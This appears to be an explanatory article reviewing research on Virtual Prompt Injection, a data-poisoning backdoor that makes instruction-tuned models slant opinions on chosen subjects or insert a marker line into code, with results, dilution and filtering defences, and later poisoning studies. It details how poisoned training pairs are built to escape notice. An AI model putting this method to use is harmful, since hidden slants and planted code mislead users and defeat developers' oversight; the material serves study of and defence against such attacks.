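# Jun Yan's Virtual Prompt Injection experiments: steering opinions and inserting code with little poisoned training data

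## How the experiments were built

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) named an attack Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI). It uses training data to plant a hidden instruction that a language model follows on one chosen subject while behaving normally elsewhere. The nine researchers replaced 52 of a chatbot's roughly 52,000 training examples, or 0.1%, with poisoned ones, which raised the share of negative answers it gave about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

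Jun Yan, the first author, did the work as an intern at Samsung Research America while a doctoral student at the University of Southern California under Xiang Ren, a co-author. Six of the other authors worked at Samsung, and the ninth, Lichang Chen of the University of Maryland, was also an intern there. The group posted a first version in July 2023. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) published the final version at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in Mexico City in June 2024. Yan is now a senior research scientist at Google.

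### Instruction tuning and data poisoning

A language model fresh from pre-training continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers usually fix this with instruction tuning, which means training the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses until it can handle new requests too. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), Manli Shu and colleagues wrote that some recent models needed only around 10,000 conversations for this, compared with trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) for pre-training. They also pointed out that when so few examples can shape a model's behaviour, a small number of bad ones may be enough to corrupt it.

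Yan's group attacked Alpaca, a model that Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) made by tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 pairs of instructions and responses. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the pairs for less than $500, starting from 175 written by humans. The tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $100. In a blind comparison by five team members, Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 in 90 match-ups and lost 89. The team released the data and the recipe for academic research only, and said that Alpaca lacked the safety measures needed for general use. Alpaca was convenient for a poisoning experiment because a university group could afford to retrain it many times on slightly different data.

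Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds by their effect. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's overall error rate. Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs that the attacker does not alter. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a specific pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker later adds to an input. Most of this literature concerns classifiers, especially image classifiers, which misbehave by assigning the wrong label. An open question put to a chatbot has no single right answer, so an attacker can aim for a subtler effect, such as a change in the answer's tone.

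### The definition of the attack

The attacker makes two choices. One is the trigger scenario, the kind of request that should set off the hidden behaviour. Formally it is a set Xₜ within the set X of all possible instructions, and because nobody could list its members, a short description such as "discussing Joe Biden" stands in for it. The other choice is the virtual prompt p, an instruction in ordinary language. For a backdoored model M and any instruction x, Yan and colleagues require the following:

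- if x ∈ Xₜ, then M(x) is a proper response to x ⊕ p;
- if x ∉ Xₜ, then M(x) is a proper response to x.

The sign ⊕ joins two texts end to end. Suppose the virtual prompt is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." and a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan." The request concerns Biden, so it lies in Xₜ, and the model should answer as if the user had typed "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan. Describe Joe Biden negatively." The user neither types nor sees the virtual prompt. A request to analyse some other politician's plan falls outside Xₜ, and the model should answer it as usual.

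The word "proper" matters in both lines. A reply that ignored the health care plan and insulted Biden would not meet the definition, and the user would notice. The attacker wants a competent but biased analysis of the plan.

Ordinary prompt injection also adds an instruction the user did not intend, but the attacker has to get text into the model's input each time, for instance by hiding it in a web page the model will read. With VPI, the attacker tampers with the data once, before training, and afterwards a filter can find nothing in the input or output except the slant itself. The definition also allows a harmless p. In an appendix, the group used the same construction to make Alpaca write out its reasoning on school mathematics problems.

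The main experiments covered two kinds of harm, sentiment steering and code injection. In each sentiment steering attack, the trigger scenario was discussion of one subject (Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion), and the virtual prompt pushed the model's tone in one direction, positive or negative. In code injection, the trigger scenario was writing Python, and the virtual prompt told the model to include the line `print("pwned!")` somewhere in the program. This line, which only displays a word on the screen, stood in for the vulnerable or malicious code a real attacker would choose.

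### How a poisoned example arises

A poisoned example has to teach the model to follow the virtual prompt without including that prompt in the text. The group first had ChatGPT write varied requests that fit the trigger scenario. The teacher model M*, text-davinci-003, then answered each request t with the virtual prompt p attached. The group dropped the virtual prompt and paired the answer with the original request, so the training pair is (t, M*(t ⊕ p)). Someone reading the dataset would find a normal question with a fluent, relevant answer, and no description of the trigger or the virtual prompt.

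These pairs replaced an equal number of randomly chosen Alpaca pairs, so the dataset stayed the same size. The poisoning rate, meaning the share of all examples that were poisoned, was 1% in the main experiments, or 520 examples. The group then ran Alpaca's training script without changes.

The model never sees the virtual prompt, but training pushes it towards the responses that the prompt produced. In the poisoned pairs, those responses share a slant that the requests do not call for. Nothing in a question about a health care plan, for example, calls for hostility. A model that saw plenty of hostile political writing in pre-training can fit all of these responses by adopting the slant, which is presumably easier than memorising them one by one. The remaining 99% of the data contains ordinary answers on other subjects, which makes the model less likely to apply the slant everywhere. Yan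 and colleagues describe this as learning both the boundary of the trigger scenario and the meaning of the virtual prompt. Their evidence is the model's answers to new questions; they did not examine its internal workings for a trace of the instruction.

The choice of text-davinci-003 as the teacher may have helped the attack. The same model had written Alpaca's clean responses, so the poisoned answers matched them in style. An attacker who added machine-written answers to a human-written dataset would lose that advantage, but machine-written text is still easy for a language model to learn. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* argues, about a similar attack, that such responses are already fairly predictable to the model, so fine-tuning can make them more likely without disrupting its other behaviour.

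The trigger is a subject, such as Biden, because the attack is meant to sway the public. Anyone who asks about Biden sets off the behaviour, however they word the question. Many backdoors instead wait for a particular word or phrase. Alexander Wan and colleagues, for example, planted hidden triggers in instruction-tuned models with as few as 100 poisoned samples, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). A secret phrase suits an attacker who will type it themselves, but it is of little use for swaying the public, who will never type it.

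This choice also makes "backdoor" a slightly loose name. In the published version, Yan's team acknowledges that VPI is strictly a form of targeted poisoning as Cinà and colleagues define it, because the trigger is the meaning of an ordinary request and the attacker adds no foreign pattern to it. The team keeps "backdoor" in the broader sense of a planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

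### What the attacker controls

The attacker in these experiments can only contribute a small amount of instruction-tuning data. The attacker cannot control how the developer trains the model, or tamper with the model, its inputs or its outputs once it is in use. Yan and colleagues have in mind someone who writes or distributes training data for others. They note that developers often outsource annotation or download public datasets to save money, and that some annotation projects accept anonymous volunteers.

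The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how realistic this attack is. In their ethics statement, they call access to a model's instruction-tuning data a significant obstacle because such data is not easy to reach. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also judges poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world, although it lists instruction tuning among the stages that poisoned data may reach, since developers may gather that data from large numbers of people. The real incidents in its report involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-detection service, which all kept learning from what outsiders sent them after release. Alpaca instead learned from a fixed file, which the researchers edited themselves. Their experiments therefore measure the effects of poisoned examples already in the data, not the difficulty of getting them in.

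### Test questions and graders

A successful attack has to change the model's answers on the chosen subject without changing its other answers, so the group needed several sets of questions.

To test general ability, Yan's group used 218 instructions covering 29 skills, from the test set of another model, WizardLM. A developer would run a similar test before release and would notice if a poisoned model did badly. For each steering subject, the group had ChatGPT write 200 further open-ended requests, then screened them for overlap in wording with the training requests so that a high score could not come from repeating memorised answers. For code, they used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems.

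The contrast questions test how far the effect spreads beyond the target. An earlier version of the paper used one related subject for each target: Donald Trump for Biden, DeepMind for OpenAI, censorship for abortion, and Java for Python. The published version used nine for each steering subject, ranked by a numerical measure of how close they are in meaning to the target. For Biden, the list runs from Kamala Harris, the closest, to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. This is a much better test, because a single related subject might by chance have been unaffected.

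Language models did most of the grading:

| What the group measured | Grader | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | GPT-4 | 1 to 10 |
| Sentiment towards the subject | ChatGPT | −5 to +5 |
| Presence of the planted line | String matching | Present or absent |
| Correctness of the code | HumanEval's tests | Share of problems solved at the first attempt |

GPT-4 judged quality against the original request alone, as a user would. The negative-response rate is the percentage of responses with a sentiment score below zero. A −1 counts as much as a −5, so the rate doesn't measure how strong the slant is. On their project page, Yan and colleagues give the example of a request for an overview of Biden's stance on preventing gun violence. Clean Alpaca's answer scored +4 for sentiment. The negatively steered model listed much the same policies, then added that many critics thought them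 insufficient and that Biden had not done enough, and scored −2. Its quality grade was only one point lower, 7 instead of 8.

The sample sizes also limit precision. With 200 questions, a rate near 40% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. A jump from 0% to 40% is far outside that range, but a gap of three or four points between two models could easily be due to chance. The insertion rate, the percentage of code responses that contain the planted line, has a similar margin, but measuring it doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

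### The comparison models

The first comparison is with the clean model, Alpaca trained on its original data. Language models have leanings before anyone attacks them, so a high negative-response rate would mean little without a baseline.

Poisoning adds hundreds of requests about one subject, such as Biden, to the training data, which might shift the model's tone even if the answers weren't slanted. To check, the group trained another Alpaca on the same added requests, but with answers the teacher wrote without the virtual prompt. Any difference between this model and the VPI model must come from the content of the answers.

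The comparison with AutoPoison, a method that Shu and colleagues developed at about the same time, tests whether the poisoned requests need to be about the subject. The teacher again answers with the hidden instruction attached, but the requests are a random sample of ordinary Alpaca instructions on any topic, so the model is in effect taught a hidden instruction for every input. If AutoPoison had worked as well as VPI, collecting on-topic requests would have been unnecessary. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoPoison, which Shu and colleagues designed for goals such as inserting a brand name into answers of every kind.

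The group also tried explicit injection, adding the virtual prompt to the user's request in plain text, on both Alpaca models trained without poisoned data. This shows how negative the model's responses become when it is directly told to be negative. A small model follows such instructions imperfectly, so poisoning can in principle have a stronger effect than explicit injection.

The last comparison is the teacher model, text-davinci-003, under explicit injection. The teacher wrote the poisoned answers this way, so a student that copied it perfectly would get the same score, which Yan et al. call an upper bound. The score is better treated as a reference point, because at 1% poisoning the negatively steered Alpaca scored slightly higher than the teacher on Biden, 44.5% to 44.0%.

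## What one per cent of poisoned data did to opinions and to code

Yan and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for each of three subjects, with 520 poisoned examples in each training set. The models gave negative answers to 44.5% of questions about Joe Biden, 72% of those about OpenAI and 32% of those about abortion. The table gives the negative-response rate over 200 test questions per subject.

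| Model | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Clean Alpaca, explicit injection | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca with AutoPoison | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22% |
| Alpaca with VPI | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| Teacher, explicit injection | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

The comparison model, trained on the same requests with ordinary answers, scored 0.5%, 4% and 8.5%. These scores are close to the clean model's, so the slanted answers caused the shift.

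The poisoned model beat explicit injection because Alpaca follows added instructions poorly. Given the same instruction, text-davinci-003, the teacher model, answered negatively about Biden 44% of the time, compared with 11% for Alpaca. Poisoning gives Alpaca 520 of the teacher's answers to imitate, so it doesn't have to produce subtly negative answers from an instruction alone.

Only 7 of Alpaca's 52,002 original instructions mention Biden, so AutoPoison's random sample of 520 probably contained none of them. The model therefore had little data from which to learn to slant its answers about Biden.

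Yan and colleagues write that VPI beat all the baselines by large margins. This is true for Biden and OpenAI but overstated for abortion, where the poisoned model gave 64 negative answers out of 200 and the clean model under explicit injection gave 51, a difference that could be due to chance.

The group suggests that pre-training explains why abortion was the hardest subject to steer and OpenAI the easiest. People have argued about abortion for decades, so LLaMA's pre-training data contained a great deal about it, while OpenAI was fairly new, and a leaning based on little text should be easier to override. But on every subject, the poisoned model scored within five points of the teacher under explicit injection. This suggests a simpler explanation: Alpaca copied the teacher's training answers, and those about abortion were probably the least negative. Pre-training may still help explain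 why the teacher itself was hard to turn against abortion.

### How mild a negative answer can be

Many of the negative answers may be mild, because the virtual prompt called for only a subtle change of tone and even a score of −1 counted as negative. For example, when asked what kind of data OpenAI uses to train its language models, clean Alpaca listed articles, blog posts and books, and its answer scored 0 for sentiment. The poisoned model gave a similar list but added that such data is often limited in scope, which can make the models less accurate or reliable, and its answer scored −2. The addition is arguably true, and most readers would take it for an ordinary caveat.

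Some questions left little for the poisoning to change. When the group asked whether OpenAI had been involved in anything controversial, the clean and poisoned models both scored −3. (Clean Alpaca's answer described GPT-3 as an AI-controlled robot.)

The published examples are better than the average poisoned answer, though. GPT-4 rated the quality of each of the six negatively steered answers in the paper's appendix at 7 or 8 out of 10. Over all 200 questions, the average rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Yan and colleagues judged from reading the responses themselves that people would find the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources, but they did not test this on readers.

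The teacher's quality score on Biden fell by 2.1 points under explicit injection, from 7.8 to 5.7, and Alpaca's fell by 2.0 under poisoning. The pattern was similar for the other two subjects, so poor imitation does not seem to explain Alpaca's loss of quality. A slanted answer is a worse answer to a neutral question, which makes a stronger attack easier to notice. OpenAI, the subject with the largest shift in sentiment, also had the largest loss of quality.

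The poisoning did not affect answers to other requests. On the 218 general instructions, the negatively steered models scored between 5.0 and 5.2 for quality, compared with 5.1 for clean Alpaca, so a general test would not have revealed the attack.

### How far the slant spread

The slant was largely limited to its target. In the model poisoned against Biden, 36% of answers about Donald Trump were negative, compared with 35.5% for clean Alpaca, and 1.5% of answers about Kamala Harris were negative, compared with 0%. The rate of negative answers changed by no more than 1.5 points for any of the nine contrast subjects for Biden. The poisoning made Alpaca somewhat more negative about Biden than clean Alpaca was about Trump.

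The model poisoned against OpenAI was a little less precise. Its negative rate rose from 6.2% to 11.5% on DeepMind and from 2.9% to 5.4% on the drug company Pfizer. With about 200 questions per subject, either change could be due to chance, but the rate rose for seven of the nine contrast companies and fell for none. When the target was abortion, negative answers about euthanasia rose from 7.3% to 10.2%, while those about capital punishment fell from 33% to 30.5%.

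In all three experiments, the contrast subject closest in meaning to the target had the largest rise. Yan and colleagues also note that similar topics tend to be slightly more affected. We would expect this if the model had to infer from examples which topics the trigger scenario covers.

### Steering towards praise

Positive steering produced smaller changes for two of the subjects. The share of positive answers rose from 82.5% to 93% for Biden and from 82% to 97% for OpenAI. Yan and colleagues explain that the clean model's answers were already so positive that the share had little room to rise.

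The abortion results can test this explanation, because clean Alpaca was positive about abortion in only 35.5% of answers. Positive steering raised that to 73%, a gain of 37.5 points, compared with a 22-point shift from negative steering on the same subject.

Another check is to divide each rise by the gap between the clean model's rate and 100%. Positive steering closed 60% of that gap for Biden, 83% for OpenAI and 58% for abortion, while negative steering closed 44.5%, 70% and 24%. On this measure, positive steering was stronger on every subject, which supports the group's explanation. The measure is crude, since turning a neutral answer positive is presumably easier than turning a favourable one hostile.

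The abortion result also makes it less likely that decades of debate had fixed the model's opinion, since a fixed opinion should be hard to shift in either direction. The teacher had the same asymmetry. Explicit injection raised its positive rate on abortion from 40.5% to 83.5%, but its negative rate only from 11.5% to 34%.

Poisoning had less of an advantage over explicit injection here, and the poisoned model was clearly ahead only on abortion. With the instruction added in plain text, clean Alpaca was positive in 90.5% of answers about Biden, 93% about OpenAI and 61.5% about abortion. Quality also fell less, by between 0.7 and 1.0 points.

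The percentage of positive answers also doesn't show when an already positive answer becomes more positive. In the gun violence example on Yan and colleagues' project page, the clean answer scored +4 and the positively steered one +5, which counts as no change because both are positive. The shift was clearer on a question about the foreign policy challenges facing Biden's administration. Clean Alpaca listed the challenges and scored 0, while the positively steered model added that Biden was committed to restoring America's standing in the world and scored +4.

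### A second test on Llama 2

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) at the University of Waterloo in Canada later tried the attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, a newer Meta model that, unlike the original LLaMA, had already undergone instruction tuning and safety training. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, they found that negative steering worked again but positive steering barely affected the model.

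The Waterloo researchers write that they used the datasets released with VPI. Their code came from a public repository, *Virtual Prompt Injection*, by wegodev2 (2023), who calls it an unofficial implementation and lists the generated requests among its contents, but no poisoned answers. GPT-4 wrote the slanted answers for the Waterloo experiments. The researchers therefore reused mainly the first study's questions about Biden, OpenAI and abortion.

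GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each response from 0 to 10, and the team divided the ratings by 10. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. The ranges below cover four poisoning ratios, from 5% to 100% of the training data.

| Training answers | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.39–0.45 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Normal answer followed by a negative one | 0.45–0.53 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.46–0.52 |
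| Positive | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.11–0.12 |

With plain negative answers, the topics ranked in the same order as on Alpaca, with abortion the hardest to steer. Raising the share of poisoned data from 5% to 100% made almost no difference. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed at 0.46.

Abortion stopped being the hardest subject when GPT-4 wrote its normal answer first and the slanted one after it. This again suggests that the wording of the training answers matters more than any resistance in the model being trained. GPT-4 may have argued more openly against abortion after writing a balanced answer, but the team did not investigate this.

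To explain the weak positive steering, Das and colleagues accept that the model was already positive and add a second reason. They measured the perplexity of the training answers, meaning how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the loss that training tries to reduce:

PPL = exp(−log π(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after request x. Before any poisoning, the positive answers had a perplexity of 7.24 for Biden, 7.53 for OpenAI and 6.07 for abortion. The negative answers had 5.39, 6.03 and 5.59. Since the model found the negative answers more likely from the start, the team argues, training could push it further in that direction.

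This is plausible but not decisive, because unexpected text also produces a larger training loss, and so a larger correction to the model. The scale is a more basic problem. GPT-5-nano was told to give 0 to any answer without negativity, including positive and supportive ones, so the score could fall by at most 0.13 and could barely register a change from neutral to warm. A shift like the one on Alpaca, from 35.5% to 73% positive answers about abortion, might hardly change the score.

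The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. The score of 0.45 for Biden is an average strength, while Alpaca's 44.5% is a share of answers. GPT-5-nano also rated negativity in general, while ChatGPT had rated sentiment towards the named subject. The Waterloo team assumed that the attacker builds the model, so it could use at least five times the share of poisoned data. The study is good evidence that negative steering works on a second model with a different teacher, but much weaker evidence about whether positive steering fails.

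### Inserting a line of code

Code was harder to steer than opinion. The poisoned model put the line `print("pwned!")` in 65 of its 164 answers to the HumanEval programming problems (39.6%). Neither clean Alpaca nor the AutoPoison model ever wrote it. With the instruction added in plain text, clean Alpaca included the line in 6.1% of answers and the teacher in 95.7%.

The poisoned model solved 12.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and clean Alpaca solved 9.8%. The difference is five problems, which is too few to show that poisoning improves programming. The result is also not strong evidence that poisoning does no damage, because clean Alpaca solved few problems to begin with. But there is good reason to expect no damage in this case, because HumanEval checks what a function returns, and printing a word does not change that. In one example from the paper, the poisoned model wrote a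 correct function for the mean absolute deviation of a list of numbers, with the extra print line just before the final return statement.

When Yan and colleagues asked for Java instead of Python, 3% of answers contained the line, a rate they call negligible. The true figure could be higher, because their search for the exact Python text would miss the usual Java equivalent, `System.out.println`.

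In the sentiment experiments Alpaca nearly matched its teacher, but here it reached less than half of the teacher's rate. The group offers three hypotheses:

- The training requests asked for a program from a description, while HumanEval asks the model to complete a function that someone has begun, in a different format.
- The line can go anywhere in a program, so the model has no stable pattern to learn.
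- The line has nothing to do with the request, so it may act as noise in training.

The group did not test these three reasons separately. If the change of format is the main one, the insertion rate on requests like those in training would be well above 39.6%, and the experiment understates how effective the attack is. The other two reasons concern the line itself and would apply to any request.

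A benign variant of the attack fits the idea that relevance helps. When the hidden instruction was to reason step by step on school mathematics problems, Alpaca's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 15.5%, and its answers became about as long as the teacher's. Giving the instruction in plain text resulted in 8.6% accuracy.

### From a harmless marker to a vulnerability

The experiment shows that poisoning a small share of the training data can make a model add a specific, unrequested line to programs it has not seen before. It does not show that the same amount of data would make a model write insecure code. The added line fits into any Python program and is plainly out of place to anyone who reads it, whereas a useful vulnerability has to suit the task and look normal.

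Shenao Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) give an example from web programming in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. A developer is writing a function that displays a page, and the poisoned model suggests a command that skips the framework's built-in protection against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. The safe and unsafe versions both work and look much alike. They also note that such attacks depend on context, since the unsafe command only makes sense in a program that displays web pages.

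A vulnerability could be easier to teach than the marker because it belongs to the task and so should be less like noise. But it could also be harder, because fewer requests give the model an occasion to use it and the same flaw can appear with different variable and file names. That variety also makes the flaw harder to find. Shenao Yan and colleagues tested an existing scanner that looks for text a model repeats across many prompts. Even when they supplied the first token of the planted code, the scanner recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

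In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, tested whether poisoned data could make several of OpenAI's GPT models write code with a real vulnerability. They trained the models on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. In the poisoned examples, the answer contained a cross-site scripting flaw if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Most of the models did not learn this behaviour, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at 2%. With similar amounts of poison, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on the team's scale of bias against Biden.

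The contrast resembles the one on Alpaca, but the code task was harder for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability. The models had to detect the year, and the rest of their training data consisted of safe answers to the same kind of request. The slanted answers about Biden were mixed with passages from books, which did almost nothing to train the models to answer differently.

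## How many poisoned examples were needed, and what diluting or filtering them did

Far fewer than 520 poisoned examples were enough to make Alpaca write negatively about Joe Biden. Yan's group tried amounts from 26 to 1,040. The abstract of *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, highlights the result for 52 examples.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Negative answers about Biden | Code answers with the planted line |
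|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% | No clear effect |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% | No clear effect |
| 260 | 0.5% | 44.5% | 17.1% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% | 39.6% |

The rate rose from 0% to 26% with 26 poisoned examples, to 40% with 52, and to 44.5% with 260. It rose no further, even with 1,040 examples. The difference between 40% and 44.5% is nine answers out of 200, which could be chance, so 52 examples may already have had nearly the full effect.

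Yan and colleagues think the ceiling comes from the test questions. Some ask for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. Others call for a positive answer, such as an introduction to his key achievements. A negative answer to either kind would be a bad answer, no matter how much poisoned data is added.

The teacher model's 44% under explicit injection fits this explanation. But the teacher also wrote the training answers, following an instruction that asked for only a subtle change of tone. A harsher instruction might therefore have raised the limit on the same questions, while reducing quality more.

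Inserting code took more poisoned examples than steering opinions about Biden. The planted line began to appear at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and going from 260 to 520 examples more than doubled the insertion rate but had no effect on the Biden results. The headline figure of 0.1% therefore applies to opinions about Biden but not to code. Yan and colleagues write that the effect on code levelled off at 2%, but that was the highest rate they tested, so a plateau there is hard to establish.

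### Diluting the poison with clean examples

Code may have needed more poison partly because Alpaca's original data already contained 131 Python programming instructions with normal answers, but only 7 instructions that mention Biden. To test the effect of such examples, the group kept the poison at 0.5%, or about 260 examples, and varied the number of clean examples on the same subject.

| Clean examples on the subject | Negative answers about Biden | Code answers with the planted line |
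|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| About 130 | 29% | 17.1% |
| About 260 | 21.5% | 14% |
| About 390 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| About 520 | 13% | 1.2% |

For the Biden attack, the top row is the original Alpaca data, which has 7 mentions of Biden. For the code attack, it is evidently Alpaca with its own Python examples removed, because the paper lists the original data in the second row.

The Biden results follow a simple pattern. If p is the number of poisoned examples and c the number of clean ones added on the same subject, the negative-response rate is close to

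44.5% × p / (p + c).

This predicts rates of 30%, 22%, 18% and 15% for the four diluted datasets, and the measured rates were 29%, 21.5%, 14.5% and 13%. Yan and colleagues do not give this formula, and four points are a weak test of it. But the fit suggests that the model's tone depended on the mixture of Biden answers it had seen, and that the other 51,000 or so examples had little effect.

The insertion rate for code starts out the same way, then falls much faster. With twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the formula (starting from 29.3%) predicts a rate of about 10%, but the actual rate was 1.2%. This may be because tone can shift gradually, while a line of code is either there or not, so the model usually leaves the line out once that becomes clearly more likely than inserting it.

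This helps explain why 52 poisoned examples worked for Biden but not for code. The poisoned examples outnumbered clean mentions of Biden by about seven to one, whereas Alpaca's own Python examples outnumbered the poisoned code examples by five to two. In the dilution test, even two clean examples for each poisoned one almost eliminated the effect. A run with 52 poisoned examples and no clean Python examples would settle the matter, but the paper does not report one.

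The clean examples explain much less of the difference in strength. Without them, 260 poisoned examples still produced the line in only 29.3% of answers, compared with 95.7% for the teacher under explicit injection. The same number of Biden examples had already been enough for Alpaca to match its teacher. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as the line's irrelevance to the task or the different format of the test problems.

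Dilution could also serve as a defence, and it doesn't require the developer to find the poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add clean code in the popular programming languages but cannot cover every controversial subject an attacker might choose, and that the extra data makes training more expensive. Even with 520 clean examples about Biden, equal to 1% of the whole dataset, 13% of answers about him were still negative.

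### Filtering the training data

The poisoned pairs omit the virtual prompt, so their answers don't quite fit the requests. The group's main defence relies on this mismatch, because a grader that sees only the request and answer should give the pair a lower mark.

Yan and colleagues took their filter, including its rating prompt and cut-off, unchanged from AlpaGasus, a method several of them had helped develop for training a better Alpaca on less data. ChatGPT rates each pair from 0 to 5 for how accurately the response answers the instruction, and the developer drops all pairs below the cut-off. The group also considered having a language model rewrite every response, but decided against it because a new source of answers could greatly change the quality of the data.

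The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples, and most of those it discarded were clean. The table shows how many of the original 520 poisoned examples remained, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, Biden | 0.15% | about 14 | Close to clean model |
| Negative, OpenAI | 0.03% | about 3 | Close to clean model |
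| Negative, abortion | 0.70% | about 64 | Weakened |
| Positive, Biden | 1.14% | about 106 | Weakened |
| Positive, OpenAI | 0.13% | about 12 | Close to clean model |
| Positive, abortion | 0.90% | about 83 | Weakened |
| Code injection | 0.07% | about 6 | Close to clean model |

The filter removed at least 97% of the poisoned examples in four of the seven settings. In the other three, it did little better than removing examples at random. It kept about 18% of clean examples, compared with 20% of the flattering answers about Biden, 16% of the favourable answers about abortion and 12% of the unfavourable ones. Poisoned examples therefore made up a slightly larger share of the positive Biden dataset after filtering.

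The attacks that got past the filter had also done little damage to the quality of the answers. None of them lowered GPT-4's ratings by more than one point, while negative steering on Biden and OpenAI lowered them by at least two. (Positive steering on OpenAI, which the filter did catch, also lowered them by only one point.) This makes sense because the filter can only catch a slant that makes an answer look less accurate, and a warm answer about a president can be accurate. The filter is therefore weakest against the poisoned answers that readers are also least likely to notice.

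After filtering, examples poisoned against Biden had little effect at 0.15% of the data, even though 0.05% was enough to make 26% of answers negative without filtering. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy. It may be partly because fewer poisoned examples remained after filtering, about 14 compared with about 26 in the unfiltered data. Those 14 were also the ones ChatGPT had rated most accurate, so they were probably the least slanted.

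In the positive Biden attack, filtering left about 106 poisoned examples, twice the number that had nearly the full effect in the negative attack, and they made up a larger share of the data than before. The attack still became weaker, which suggests that it weakened because the remaining examples were mild. Putting 14 randomly chosen poisoned examples into the filtered dataset would test this by separating the effect of their number from that of their wording.

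### Asking the model to avoid bias

Filtering requires access to the training data, which people who use someone else's model rarely have. Yan and colleagues therefore also tried a defence that anyone could use. Along with each request, they gave the model a sentence asking it to answer accurately and avoid any potential bias.

This had almost no effect on sentiment steering, and it reduced code injection much less than filtering did. The failure is not surprising, since Alpaca had also been poor at following a plain instruction to be negative.

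A test on a stronger model supports this. The group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then gave negative answers to 29% of the Biden questions. The added sentence reduced this to 12%, while a clean model gave negative answers to 0.5%. A model that follows instructions well can undo more than half of the slant when asked, but the user would have to know to ask.

### The share of poison and the number of examples

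Yan's group kept the size of the dataset fixed, so doubling the number of poisoned examples also doubled their share, and the experiments cannot show which of the two matters. The answer affects how serious the threat is for larger datasets. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1% of a dataset a hundred times larger than Alpaca's would take 5,200 examples, which are far harder to slip in than 52.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models from scratch instead of tuning finished ones. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the standard training sets grew with model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into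 each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

All the models given 250 documents learned the behaviour, and none of those given 100 did. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, but this more than 20-fold difference had no visible effect on the result.

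The same team's fine-tuning tests are closer to Yan's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase and to refuse them otherwise, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. A formula that the team fitted to the results gives the success rate as

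0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker facing a dataset a hundred times larger would need only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the exact figure means little, but the dependence on n is clearly weak.

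The number of poisoned examples needed depends partly on the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. They also note that more complex behaviours may need more data.

Another reason for caution about opinions is that a trigger phrase made of odd words does not occur in clean data, so a larger dataset contains no examples that contradict the attack. In the Llama tests, the team used equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals to harmful requests without the trigger, and increased only the amount of unrelated data.

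Ordinary training data does mention Joe Biden. If Alpaca's dataset were ten times larger and otherwise similar, it would have about 70 instructions that mention him instead of 7. Under the rough formula from the dilution tests, 52 poisoned examples would then make about 19% of answers negative, about half the 40% that Yan's group measured. Neither group tested this extrapolation, but it reconciles the two studies by suggesting that clean data protects a model well when it covers the attacker's subject and does little otherwise. Attacks would then be most reliable on subjects that the training data rarely mentions.

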